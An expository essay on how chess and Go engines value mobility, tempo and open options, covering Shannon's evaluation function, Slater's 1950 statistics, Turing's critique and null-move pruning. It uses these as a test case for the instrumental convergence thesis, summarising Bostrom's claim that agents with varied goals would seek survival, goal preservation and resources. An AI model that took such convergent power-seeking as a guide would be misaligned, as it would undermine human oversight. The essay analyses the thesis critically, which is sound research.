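# Mobility, Tempo and Option Value in Game Engines as a Small Case of Instrumental Convergence

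## How a game engine chooses a move, and the terms needed to discuss it

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go, usually by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The people who designed the first chess engines had to decide what makes an unfinished position good. They listed a few features, such as strong pieces, control of the board, no wasted time and a large choice of moves. None of these is itself a win, because a player wins at chess only by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot answer.

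Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, so AI agents with little else in common would seek the same few means. This is hard to test on very capable agents with arbitrary goals. It is easier to test on game engines, which are small, have exact rules, and have been measured for decades. The question is whether the weight that engines give to open options is a small instance of instrumental convergence or only looks like one.

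### Minimax on a small tree

The classic rule for choosing a move is minimax, under which an engine plays the move that gives it the best score if the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the engine. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) worked out the procedure for chess while engineers were still building the computers that might run it.

Suppose White has two legal moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. One move by one player is a ply, so the tree of possible moves is two plies deep and ends in four positions. The engine stops at these positions, which programmers call leaves, and gives each a score that is positive if White is better off and negative if Black is.

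| White's move | Leaf after Black's first reply | Leaf after Black's second reply | Score White can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −3 | −3 |
| B | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The engine works backward from the leaves. After A, Black chooses −3 over +8 because it is the lower score. After B, the lowest score Black can reach is +1. White compares −3 with +1 and plays B. Black decides which leaf the game reaches after White's move, so A is worse for White even though it leads to the best leaf on the tree and its two leaves have the higher average (2.5 against 1.5).

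A deeper search repeats the same calculation. At four plies the engine takes the minimum over Black's last replies, then the maximum over White's second moves, then the minimum over Black's first replies, and then the maximum over the moves White can play now. The engine scores only the leaves directly, and every earlier position gets its score from them. An engine that rewards a feature is therefore rewarding its presence several plies later, after the opponent has done what he can to prevent it.

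### Scoring a game that is not over

If an engine could search every line of play to the end, it would not need to evaluate the leaves, because each would be a win, a draw or a loss. Shannon calculated that chess has far too many lines for this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10<sup>120</sup> lines. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Go has even more lines. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* put the number of possible moves per turn at roughly 40 in chess and more than 250 in Go, where games also last far longer.

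A few games can be played perfectly without a deep search. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. To judge a position, an engine writes the size of each pile in binary, one number under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of one, two and three matches (01, 10, 11) have two ones in each column, so the player to move is in a losing position. An engine with this rule plays perfectly by looking one ply ahead. Chess has no known rule of this kind, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find a simple one.

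Chess engines therefore rely on an approximate evaluation function, a rule for scoring a leaf where the game is not yet decided. It adds up features that tend to accompany winning across many positions. Shannon's example counted the pieces, deducted something for weak pawns and added a small bonus for the number of legal moves. He took the features from the maxims of chess teaching and warned that these have only "a kind of statistical validity", because one can probably construct a position where any given maxim fails.

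An exact evaluation function for chess would return only three values, for a win, a draw or a loss, while an approximate one returns a range. Shannon thought a range was appropriate because players make mistakes. The smallest winning advantage is as good as mate next move for a perfect player, but a fallible one will win easily when a queen ahead and may find it very hard when only a pawn ahead. A mobility term is therefore useful only to an engine that can't search chess to the end, though the winning positions of an engine that could might still have high mobility.

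An evaluation function has to be fast. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that if evaluation is so slow that the engine can look only one move ahead, there is almost no search. The function should also be applied only to quiet positions, where no captures or other forcing moves are pending. If White's queen captures Black's and the search stops there, White appears to be a queen ahead, although Black recaptures on the next ply. Shannon proposed following such moves until the position settles, and only then scoring it.

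Hand-written evaluation functions became much more elaborate than his sketch. *Giraffe* (2015), a project to train a chess evaluation function by machine learning, began by examining Stockfish's, and ranked that open-source program as the strongest engine of the day. Stockfish's function had nine parts, including one that gave every piece a score for being on the board and another that gave pieces bonuses for the number of moves open to them.

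### The vocabulary of advantage

Chess players name a square by its column, a to h, and its row, 1 to 8, counted from White's side.

Material is the total strength of a player's pieces. On the traditional scale that Shannon used, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so a player who trades a knight for a rook gains two points.

Chessprogramming wiki's *Mobility* defines mobility as the number of legal moves open to a player, and the word has that meaning here unless otherwise noted. On an empty board, a knight has two moves from a corner and eight from the centre. Programmers often adjust the count because many legal moves are pointless or suicidal. For example, according to *Giraffe*, Stockfish's mobility bonus for a bishop left out squares that enemy pawns controlled.

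Space means the squares or points that a player controls and can deny to the opponent. *Gliders2012* (2012), a paper on simulated robot football that looked to chess for ideas about scoring a position, describes one measure, in which a side controls a square if it attacks the square with more pieces than the other side does. White pawns on d4 and e4 attack c5, d5, e5 and f5, and a Black knight that settles on any of those squares risks capture by a pawn. Space and mobility usually rise together, because denying squares to the opponent's pieces leaves the opponent with fewer moves, but a player may also control a large area with pieces that have few good squares of their own.

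A tempo is one turn to move, treated as something a player can gain, use or lose. A rook that goes from h1 to h5 and then to h8 takes two turns to make a trip it could have made in one, so it loses a tempo unless the stop at h5 created a threat. A knight that attacks the enemy queen as it comes into play gains a tempo, because the opponent has to use a turn to move the queen away.

Having the turn is usually an advantage, but in zugzwang the player to move would be better off passing. For example, neither player wants to move when White has a king on d6 and a pawn on c7 and Black has only a king on c8. If Black is to move, the king's only legal move is to b7. White's king then moves to d7, the pawn becomes a queen, and White wins. If White is to move, White must either abandon the pawn or play the king to c6, which draws by stalemate because Black has no legal move and is not in check.

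Shannon showed how much the obligation to move matters by considering a version of chess that allows passing. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of a position with no winning move. Black therefore has no winning move either, so White can always get at least a draw. No one has found a proof this short for actual chess, where players must move.

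Option value is the extra worth of being able to choose later, when more is known. Castling in chess, a combined move of king and rook that usually brings the king to safety, is an example. A player who has moved neither piece can wait to see where the attack comes before deciding whether to castle. Moving the rook permanently rules out castling on that side, even if the rook goes straight back. Both players can see the whole position, so a player who waits learns only which reply the opponent chose and what the search finds from a later position.

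Mobility is not the same as option value. A player with twenty legal moves that all lose has a mobility of twenty but no option value. An engine can count moves with little computation, and using that count as a sign of option value relies on a guess that a player with more moves will more often have a good one. The appendix to Shannon's paper comes closer to describing option value. Under the heading "Commitments, attacks and options", he listed pieces tied down to guarding something and attacks that let a player decide whether to make an exchange.

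### Why the count means less in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Stones do not move once placed. Almost every empty point is a legal move, so Black begins with 361 moves, White then has 360, and the number falls by about one a turn however well either side plays. Both players choose from nearly the same set of points, so the difference in their mobility, which a chess engine might calculate, stays close to zero even when one side is losing heavily.

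Counting material is also a poor guide to who is ahead in Go, because all stones have the same value, as Cazenave observed in *Strategic Evaluation in Complex Domains*. Go programmers therefore lacked the quickly computed evaluation that chess programmers had from the start.

Go has related concepts in liberties and influence. Liberties are the empty points next to a stone or a connected group of stones, and a group with none left is captured and removed from the board. A single stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in the corner. Liberties resemble mobility in that they count open points, but they belong to one group rather than a whole side, and they measure how far that group is from capture. Influence is more like space. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) treats it as a field around the stones that falls off smoothly with distance,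 at least in the opening, and ranges from full domination of a point to no effect on it.

Go is the extreme case, and other games fall in between. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes material and mobility as important guides in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It says they work only to a limited extent in Othello, where players flip each other's discs.

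### Final goals, instrumental goals and the thesis

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. For a chess engine, checkmate is the final goal and an extra rook is an instrumental one.

Arbital's encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* uses chess to warn against confusing an engine's goal with behavior that serves it. Someone who watches an engine guard its pawns for thirty moves might conclude that it has a drive to protect pawns. But the engine will give up a pawn when doing so leads to checkmating its opponent. It guarded its pawns as a by-product of choosing moves that lead to mate.

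The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the general claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain "convergent" instrumental values, because attaining them makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His candidates were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. By this argument, an agent that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather resources without limit.

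Bostrom's list does not include open options by name. The closest item is resource acquisition, since having more resources widens what an agent can do. He added that an agent competing with others of similar power may not benefit from acquiring more, and he thought the strategic complications were poorly understood. This qualification bears directly on board games such as chess, where an engine always has an opponent.

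Hand-written evaluation functions also complicate the comparison with instrumental convergence. Arbital stresses that an agent needs no separate drive towards a convergent means, because choosing whatever best serves the goal is enough to produce the behaviour. But an engine with a mobility term does score mobility separately. A programmer did the instrumental reasoning and wrote the term, and the engine only adds it to the evaluation. A tendency towards mobility is therefore better evidence of convergence when nobody wrote it in.

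The larger difficulty is that Bostrom refers to both a range of goals and a range of situations, and a quantity can be useful across one but not the other. Suppose V<sub>g</sub>(s) is the best result that a player with goal g can secure from position s. One claim is that when the goal is fixed as checkmate, positions with more open moves tend to have a higher V<sub>g</sub>. The other is that, of two given positions, the one with more options has the higher V<sub>g</sub> for most goals, under some way of counting goals. POWER, the measure that Alexander Turner and co-authors devised for their theorems on power-seeking, takes the second approach by averaging over goals.

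Evidence for the first claim, that mobility helps in many positions under one goal, does not establish the second, that it helps under many different goals. Mobility is a handicap for a player whose aim is to have no legal moves left, even if it helps everyone who plays for checkmate. The instrumental convergence thesis is mainly about the second claim. Bostrom offered it as a way to predict what an agent will do when we know almost nothing about its final goals. We know exactly what a chess engine's goal is, and engines mainly supply evidence for the first claim, from thousands of positions under that single goal.

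A single game contains many smaller goals, such as trapping a bishop, promoting a pawn or sheltering the king, and open lines can help with all of them. This brings the two claims only partly closer, because these goals matter as steps towards checkmate and so vary far less than goals drawn from everything an agent might want. A more direct test would keep the board and pieces, change the rule for winning, and see whether mobility still helps.

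## Measuring mobility in chess, 1950 to 1987

### Ten moves for a pawn

Shannon's evaluation function gave mobility a definite price. If Δ stands for White's count of a feature minus Black's, the score of a position is

f(P) = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The first five terms cover kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights (N), and pawns. D counts doubled pawns, which share a column with another pawn of the same colour. S counts backward pawns, whose neighbours have moved ahead and can no longer protect them, and I counts isolated pawns, which have no neighbours on either side. M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes checkmate outweigh everything else, and the dots stand for terms Shannon left out. With these weights, ten extra legal moves are worth one extra pawn.

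The Danish Gambit shows how the terms combine. In this opening, White gives up pawns to clear lines for the stronger pieces. After 1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.c3 dxc3 4.Bc4 cxb2 5.Bxb2, White has lost three pawns and Black has lost one. The table lists how many legal moves each side would have if it were that side's turn.

| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
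| Queens | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Bishops and knights | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Pawns | 5 | 7 | 1 | −2.0 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 48 | 29 | 0.1 | +1.9 |
| Total | | | | −0.6 |

White's queen has 14 moves and the two bishops have 16 between them, while Black's queen has four and one of Black's bishops has none. This extra mobility almost makes up for White's two missing pawns. Raising the weight on mobility from 0.1 to 0.2 would bring the total to +1.3, and an engine that would otherwise avoid the gambit would play it.

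Shannon called the 0.1 weight on mobility a rough estimate and had no data behind it. He took the idea from the maxim that rooks belong on open columns, which he treated as one case of a broader principle that the side with more mobility has the better game, other things being equal. His appendix listed fifteen features for a fuller function and left their weights to be set by "some experimental procedure".

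### Slater's master games

Six months after Shannon's paper appeared, Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) tried to measure the value of mobility by comparing positions from master games with the results of those games. Slater, a psychiatrist (Chessprogramming wiki, *Eliot Slater*), presented the work at a conference on information theory in London. Shannon was a major participant, according to Hodges's *Conference on Information theory, 26-29 September 1950*, and Alan Turing spoke in the discussion although he was not on the programme.

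Slater thought Shannon's fifteen features could be reduced to three, which he called material, structure and function. Material was easy to count. Structure meant the pawn formation, and he found no single scale for it. Function seemed to him largely the same as mobility, so he set out to measure mobility.

His games came from five tournaments (St Petersburg 1914, New York 1916, London 1922, Hastings 1922 and Kecskemét 1927) and two matches, Capablanca against Alekhine in 1927 and Alekhine against Euwe. The paper dates the second match to 1933, though Alekhine and Euwe played for the world title in 1935.

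To value a kind of position, Slater took all the games that contained it and calculated (w − b)/(w + d + b), where w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins. The value is +1 if White always wins and −1 if Black always wins. An extra pawn at move 20 had a value of +0.27 when White held it and −0.21 when Black did. If a draw counts as half a point, White scored about 64% of the points when a pawn ahead and about 40% when a pawn behind.

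A lead in material was therefore worth having, but it usually came late. One player or the other had won material by move 20 in only 98 of 350 games. In the other games, an engine choosing moves in the first half would need a finer measure of who was doing better.

Slater then charted mobility through 78 games that one side won by move 40. Both players had more moves available as they brought out their pieces and fewer as they exchanged them. The eventual winners had more moves available on average than the losers throughout, and the gap widened.

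A much larger modern sample shows the same pattern. *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023) counted legal moves in 2,977 games from the 2021 World Rapid and Blitz Championships and found that winners generally finished with more of them. The paper gives two reasons. Some winners had more pieces. At a high level, where piece counts are usually equal, the winners had placed their pieces better.

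The first of those reasons is a problem for Slater's 78 games. Capturing a rook also takes away the moves the opponent could have made with it, so a widening gap in mobility may only reflect a widening gap in material. The sample also left out draws and long games, where one would look for a lead in mobility that did not produce a win.

### The fitted line

Slater's main calculation avoided the first problem, because it used only games in which neither player had won material by move 20. For these he compared the value of the position with White's advantage in mobility, M, and found that the points lay close to a straight line:

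f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658M

The surviving online text prints M as White's degrees of freedom (Slater's term for legal moves) minus Black's. It also gives M limits of +1 and −1, which cannot be right for a plain difference, since that often reaches five or ten. Slater must have divided by something. The likeliest divisor is the total number of moves open to both sides:

M = (White's moves − Black's moves) / (White's moves + Black's moves)

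This matches the form of his formula for the value of a position, and it reaches +1 or −1 only when one player has no moves. It is still an inference, because the paper does not state the division.

On this reading, if White has 33 moves and Black has 27, M is 6/60, or 0.1, and the line gives a value of about +0.25. If the two sides have equal mobility, the value is +0.086, a small advantage for White that presumably comes from moving first. The line cannot hold at the extremes, because it passes +1, the highest possible value, once White has about three and a half times as many moves as Black.

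The line can also be used to check Shannon's guess that a lead of ten moves is worth a pawn. Averaged over the two colours, Slater's extra pawn changed the value of a position by 0.24. For mobility to produce the same change, M has to rise by 0.24/1.658, or about 0.145, which is a lead of about nine moves when the two players have 60 between them. The agreement is only rough, since it depends on the inferred divisor and compares two different groups of games, but Shannon's weight was evidently about the right size.

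The number of games used to fit the line is uncertain. Slater gave a total of 350 games when he discussed material, but 380 games level in material when he fitted the line. Since 98 of the 350 had a material lead, only 252 were level, so either the 380 include other games or one of the figures is wrong. The Chessprogramming wiki describes all 350 games as level in material after move 20, which contradicts Slater's account of the 98.

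Slater also compared mobility with control of space. He counted the squares in the opponent's half of the board that a player could deny to the opponent for at least one move, and found a correlation of 0.83 with mobility. This means that each measure accounts for about 69% of the variation in the other, so Slater overstated the match a little when he called the two concepts nearly identical. Without giving figures, he also described "development", or bringing out the pieces, as largely a gain in mobility, and said that the player with more mobility nearly always had the initiative.

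### How well mobility predicted results

Averages can fall on a straight line even when individual games vary widely, so Slater asked how often someone judging by mobility at move 20 would get the result of a single game wrong. He gave the answer in points per hundred games.

| Method of classifying games | Error points per 100 games |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 89 |
| Mobility at move 20 | 63 |
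| Mobility and material at move 20 | 55 |

The figure of 89 makes sense only if some mistakes count more than others. White wins, draws and Black wins were almost equally common in Slater's games. If they were exactly equal, a random guess would be wrong two times in three, which would give 67. But suppose that confusing a draw with a win by either side adds one point, and confusing a White win with a Black win adds two. Of the nine equally likely pairs of guess and result, three are correct, four add one point and two add two points, so the average is 8/9 of a point, or 89 per hundred games.

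Mobility cut the error by 26 points, or a little under a third, and material cut it by another eight. Slater called the efficiency "rather low". It looks even lower when compared with calling every game a draw, which would be wrong by one point in two games out of three and give an error of 67, only four points worse than the ranking by mobility. However, calling every game a draw never risks a two-point error, whereas predicting from a ranking means picking winners.

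No measure taken at move 20 could have eliminated the error, because players later lose drawn positions and draw won ones. Slater used Alekhine's annotations of tournament games to estimate that such mistakes accounted for nearly 40 points per hundred. If that is roughly the lowest possible error, mobility and material together achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over random guessing.

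Slater concluded that once a computer had dealt with immediate tactics, it might play "strategically tolerable" chess by maximising the difference between its own mobility and its opponent's over a series of moves.

### Turing's laundry

In MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* (1950), Turing accepted the statistics. He said mobility might be a useful measure of who stands better in normal play, but it did not follow that a player should try to maximise it. He compared that inference to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash each week.

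Positions where he is right are easy to find. Suppose each side has opened by moving the pawn in front of its king two squares. If White now plays a knight to f3, a standard move, White will have 27 legal moves. If White instead brings the queen out to g4, White will have 39. A program that maximised its mobility one move ahead would choose the queen move. Black can then play a knight to f6, attacking both the queen and the pawn on e4, and White has to use another turn to move the queen.

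Minimising the opponent's moves has a similar fault. A player in check often has only three or four legal replies, so a program built to minimise those replies would give check whenever it could, even when the check achieved nothing. Slater had argued that mobility was fundamental because checkmate reduces the opponent's legal moves to zero, but stalemate does too, and it is a draw.

In his reply to MacDonald and colleagues, Slater took Turing to mean that strategic advantage causes mobility rather than the other way round. He did not accept this, saying that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before a strategic advantage can be detected in any other way.

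If Slater's observation was correct, it would rule out one version of the laundry theory, in which a player first gains a visible advantage and extra mobility follows. It would not rule out a common cause. A stronger player places pieces better, which produces more legal moves by move 20 and a win by move 40. Mobility could come first because it is easier to count than the other things that good placement brings. The paper gives no figures for the timing, so the claim rests on Slater's impression of the games.

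Turing's warning would apply even if mobility did help cause wins. The masters in Slater's sample chose moves for many reasons, and the moves that gave them more mobility were usually good in other ways as well. A program that selected moves for mobility alone would reach the kinds of positions that masters avoid, where the fitted line might not hold.

Slater's proposal was more careful than the one Turing attacked. Slater compared the two players' mobility over a series of moves, after the program had dealt with tactics, while Turing spoke of a player's own mobility at the next move. Turing doubted that anyone could foresee mobility many moves ahead. Later engines could do so to some extent, because they count moves at the leaves of a search, and a search would include the knight's move to f6.

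The disagreement matters for instrumental convergence because an instrumental goal has to help bring about the final one. If mobility is like the shirts, it is only a sign of advantage, and valuing it does not help an engine win. To test this, one would change how much a player values mobility, keep everything else the same and see whether it wins more often. Slater could not do this with his data, because he only observed games that other people had played. Turing came close to suggesting such a test when he asked for a more experimental approach. He said that anyone without a computer could write down definite rules for choosing moves and obey them as a "paper machine".

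F. L. Stumpers, who had discussed Shannon's paper with the former world champion Max Euwe, objected that too much stress on mobility would take players back to the classical school of Siegbert Tarrasch. He argued that Réti, Euwe and Alekhine had shown in the 1920s that mobility and space also bring "a great responsibility". His example was Alekhine's Defence, in which Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility.

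In one common line of Alekhine's Defence (1.e4 Nf6 2.e5 Nd5 3.c4 Nb6 4.d4), White has 37 legal moves and Black has 19. Material is level, so Shannon's formula puts White 1.8 pawns ahead. But White has to defend three advanced pawns that Black intends to attack. Strong players have kept choosing the defence as Black, which they would be unlikely to do if it left them nearly two pawns behind. Slater answered that chess has its fashions and that the modern school's low opinion of mobility need not be final.

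The statistician I. J. Good thought that mobility might be enough for judging strategy but not tactics. Like Shannon, he wanted the machine to score only quiet positions, and he thought mobility could serve as the measure there. Slater agreed, and said that the machine should follow forcing lines at least five or six moves deep.

### Mobility in programs, and the studies of 1987

By the 1970s some programmers had gone further than Shannon and made mobility the main part of the evaluation. According to Tony Marsland's notes on the 1974 World Computer Chess Championship, reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, two programs, Freedom and Papa, did this. They divided the computer's number of legal moves by the opponent's, where Shannon had subtracted one from the other.

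The choice between subtracting and dividing can change which position an engine prefers. Subtraction ranks a position with 40 moves against 30 above one with 12 against 4, because the leads are ten and eight. Division ranks the second position higher, because the ratios are 1.33 and 3. Slater's M, if he divided by the total, always ranks positions in the same order as the ratio does. It gives great weight to an opponent who is nearly out of moves.

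Papa also multiplied the ratio of moves by the ratio of squares controlled and took the logarithm of the product. Its programmers called the result the "entropy" of the position. Marsland's notes report no clear merit in the logarithm except that it kept the score within bounds in extreme positions. Taking a logarithm never changes which of two positive numbers is larger, so if this had been Papa's whole evaluation, minimax would have chosen the same moves without the logarithm. The logarithm could affect the choice of move only when Papa added the result to other terms.

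Computers also made it possible to repeat Slater's measurements on far more positions. Hartmann (1987), in *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games*, analysed 62,965 positions from grandmaster play. For each of ten features, several of them common in evaluation functions, he calculated the average value for the eventual winners and for the eventual losers. He concluded that this was an excellent way to test whether a feature was relevant but that it gave no reliable information about the features' relative importance. The method therefore could not supply the weights that Shannon had left open.

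The second part of the study dealt with mobility, and returned to Slater's work and to that of Adriaan de Groot, whose counts of legal moves in master games Shannon had used. Hartmann analysed 60,177 positions and compared four ways of counting:

- legal moves
- pseudo-legal moves, which follow the rules for each piece but may leave the player's own king in check
- squares attacked, counting a square again for each piece that attacks it
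- distinct squares attacked, counting each square once

The four counts can differ a good deal in a single position. A player in check may have two legal moves and thirty pseudo-legal ones, and a pawn attacks squares diagonally but normally moves straight ahead. Over the whole set of positions, however, they were highly correlated. The relation between mobility and winning is therefore unlikely to depend on the definition used, and a programmer could choose whichever count was quickest to compute.

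*Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, published in the same year, accepted that all the usual definitions of mobility correlate highly with having a good position and with eventually winning, but denied that mobility was fundamental. It proposed other definitions as more useful and argued that an extensive "second-order" analysis of mobility would not be worth the effort. Apart from that practical point, the main disagreement was still the one between Turing and Slater. Thirty-seven more years of counting had made the correlation much more secure, but counts from finished games could not show whether players won because they pursued mobility.

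Slater had ended his paper by speculating that many other games, "from draughts to war", would turn out to involve the same concept, with advantage lying in a difference in mobility. He offered data only from chess. Draughts suits the idea unusually well, because a player who cannot move loses. The guess is narrower than Bostrom's thesis in one respect, because it concerns a lead over an opponent and so does not cover an agent with no opponent, such as the one that only wants more digits of pi.

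## The value of a tempo, and of moves held in reserve

Mobility entered chess engines as a term in the evaluation function, with a weight that programmers could adjust. Some engines, including Stockfish, have also scored leaf positions slightly higher for the player to move. But the assumption that having the move is an advantage has influenced search more than evaluation. Since the early 1990s, chess engines have used it to decide which lines they can stop examining.

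### Passing as a test

Minimax engines already had one way to skip lines without changing the result of the search. In the two-ply tree where White chose between A and B, move B guaranteed +1, while A led to +8 or −3. If an engine examines B first and then finds the reply to A worth −3, it can skip the other reply, because Black can already hold White to less than B guarantees. Programmers call this method alpha-beta pruning and call each early stop a cut-off. At each position the engine keeps a threshold, β, for the player to move. Once that player is sure of β or better, the opponent will avoid the position, so the engine can stop searching it.

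Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, defined a null move as a pass, which changes whose turn it is and nothing else. Chess forbids passing, but an engine can still try a pass inside its search. If a player can pass and still reach β, a real move should reach it too, because almost every position offers a move better than passing. Beal noted that this is true even for a losing player, who can usually move to reduce or delay the loss.

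Hyatt (1997), who wrote the chess program Crafty, explained that a pass lets the opponent move twice in a row, which is enough to attack a queen and then take it. If the opponent can do no harm even with two moves, the player who passed must have a very good position.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, set out the usual procedure. When the engine reaches a position with d plies left to search, it does the following:

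1. If the player to move is in check, or the previous move was also a pass, it goes straight to step 5. A player in check can't pass without losing the king, and two passes in a row only bring back the same position.
2. It passes, which gives the opponent the turn.
3. It searches the new position to a depth of d − 1 − R plies, where R is an extra reduction, typically 2 or 3. It asks only whether the player who passed still scores at least β.
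4. If so, it abandons the position.
5. If not, it searches the real moves to the normal depth.

For example, suppose White has found a move that guarantees a lead of half a pawn. The engine then examines a different move, which loses a knight, leaving Black to move with eight plies left to search. White will reject this line if Black can hold White's lead to half a pawn or less, so β is −0.5 from Black's side. With R = 2, the engine passes for Black and searches five more plies, instead of the seven it would search after a real move. It finds that White is still 2.2 pawns behind even with the free turn. Black's score of +2.2 is above −0.5, so the engine drops the line without trying any of Black's legal moves.

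If White could have used the free turn to win back the knight and finish 0.9 ahead, Black's score would have been −0.9. That is below the threshold, so the engine would have had to search Black's real moves.

*The All-Important Null-Move* estimates the saving from a null move by assuming 35 legal moves in a position. Searching the pass means searching one branch instead of 35, or about 3% of the work. This overstates the saving, because an engine with alpha-beta pruning often gets its cut-off from the first real move it tries. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu attributed most of the benefit to the shallower search after the pass.

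### From quiet positions to the whole search

In the 1970s, the Soviet program Kaissa let a player pass when ahead in material. Beal gave the pass, or null move, a more general role around 1990, starting from the problem of finding quiet positions to score. Suppose White's only capture is to take a pawn with a knight, after which Black takes the knight. An engine that had to follow every capture would score the position as a loss of two pawns, although White can decline the capture. Programmers therefore let each player stop capturing and keep the current score. Beal recognised that stopping was the same as passing, and that the idea did not depend on captures or on chess.

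Beal's search scores the pass first and then tries the real moves, stopping as soon as the best score reaches the threshold. Many lines end almost at once because the pass is already good enough, so the search can often finish without a depth limit. When the evaluation counts only material, the search follows captures. Beal then ran a second search of the same kind, using the first as its evaluation. The second search also picked out checks, attacks and defences, perhaps four of the about 35 moves in an average position, although he had written no rules for recognising them.

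Beal added checkmate recognition to this double search and tested it on 300 tactical puzzles from a 1945 book by Fred Reinfeld. It solved 276. Belle, a special-purpose chess machine, had solved 273 with three minutes for each puzzle. After adjusting for the number of positions each machine examined per second, Beal calculated that his program could match Belle's score with about a fifteenth of the effort. Puzzles with a sharp tactical solution suit this method well, and he warned that it might do less well on other positions.

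Most chess engines adopted the version of the null move developed by Goetsch and Campbell in 1990 and Donninger in 1993, which puts the pass in the main search and follows it with a search of reduced depth. The search after the pass deepens along with the main search, which helps the engine discover passes it had scored too highly. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu reported that programs using null moves or similar pruning had won every World Computer Chess Championship since 1992. Those programs also differed from their rivals in other ways, so we can't tell from the titles alone how much the null move helped.

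David-Tabibi and Netanyahu measured the effect of R more directly by searching 138 tactical problems to ten plies with the same engine. Raising R from 1 to 2 reduced the positions examined from 11.0 billion to 1.9 billion and the problems solved from 71 to 66. With R = 3, the engine examined 0.9 billion positions and solved 65 problems. They did not test the engine without null moves, so these figures do not show the full saving from using them.

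A larger reduction also made the engine miss more threats. On 434 problems with a forced mate in four moves, it found 433 mates with R = 1, 385 with R = 2 and 379 with R = 3. A five-ply search does not show a threat that takes seven plies to carry out, so a player can seem safe after a pass when the position is already lost. Programmers accepted this risk because the time saved let the engine search deeper everywhere else.

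One way to balance the two is to change R during the search. According to David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, Heinz used R = 3 near the top of the tree and R = 2 lower down, which cut search effort by 10 to 30 percent compared with a fixed R = 2 without weakening the engine's tactics. Gains in actual play are harder to establish. In a 2007 test recorded in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Pruning Test Results*, the programmer Mark Lefler raised R from 3 to 4 in deeper searches when the player to move had at least two pieces. His engine gained just over 50 points on the Elo scale of playing strength against its old version, but only about 20 against other programs, a gain within the test's margin of error.

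These experiments come closer than Slater's counts to the kind of test Turing wanted. They support the claim that a pass is so rarely the best choice that an engine can assume it never is, accept some mistakes, and still benefit overall. Programmers supplied this assumption, as they did the mobility term, so its success is evidence only about chess.

### When every move makes things worse

Zugzwang breaks the assumption. Consider a position with only kings and one pawn each:

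| | King | Pawn |
|---|---|---|
| White | d5 | e4 |
| Black | f4 | e5 |

The pawns block each other. Each king protects its own pawn and attacks the other one. If it is Black's turn, Black's king has five legal moves, to e3, f3, g3, g4 or g5, and all of them leave the e5 pawn unprotected. White takes it and then wins by promoting the e4 pawn.

If Black could pass, White would have the same problem. White's king also has five legal moves, to c4, c5, c6, d6 or e6, and each abandons the pawn on e4. Black would take it and win. The player to move therefore loses, but an evaluation based on material and mobility would score the position as level, because material is equal and both players have five moves.

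Suppose an engine reaches this position with Black to move, five plies left to search and β at 0. With R = 2, it passes for Black and searches two plies. White moves the king, Black takes the pawn, and the score is +1 for Black. That is above β, so the engine stops searching the position and treats it as good for Black, even though Black is lost. A deeper search after the pass would make the mistake worse, since it would reach positions where Black promotes a pawn. In most positions, the score after a pass is a minimum for what the player can achieve, but David-Tabibi and Netanyahu pointed out that it is a maximum in zugzwang.

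Zugzwang is rare while many pieces remain, because a player can usually find a harmless move with one of them. It is common in endings with only kings and pawns. The simplest safeguard is therefore to turn off the null move when the player to move has only a king and pawns, or only a few other pieces. This adds little search time, since these positions have fewer legal moves and are quicker to search anyway.

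Chessprogramming wiki's *Double Null Move* describes another safeguard, proposed in 1997 by the programmer Vincent Diepeveen, whose engine allowed two passes in a row. In the example, Black passes and White passes back, so Black has to move and loses the pawn. Because White's pass refutes Black's, the engine does not cut off the line. Each pass uses up R + 1 plies of search depth, so the engine has to see the loss with 2R + 2 fewer plies. The wiki suggests that this probably takes too much computation in the middle of a game, when zugzwang is rare, and does not recommend it for pawn endings either.

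David-Tabibi and Netanyahu proposed verified null-move pruning, which checks the result of a successful pass before relying on it. When the score after the pass reaches β, the engine shortens the remaining search by one ply and examines the real moves, using ordinary null-move cut-offs within that smaller search to save computation. If a real move also reaches β, the engine abandons the position as usual. If none does, passing is better than every legal move, so the position must be zugzwang, and the engine searches it again at the original depth. In the example, the engine would try Black's five king moves, find that they all lose the pawn, and discard the score it got from passing.

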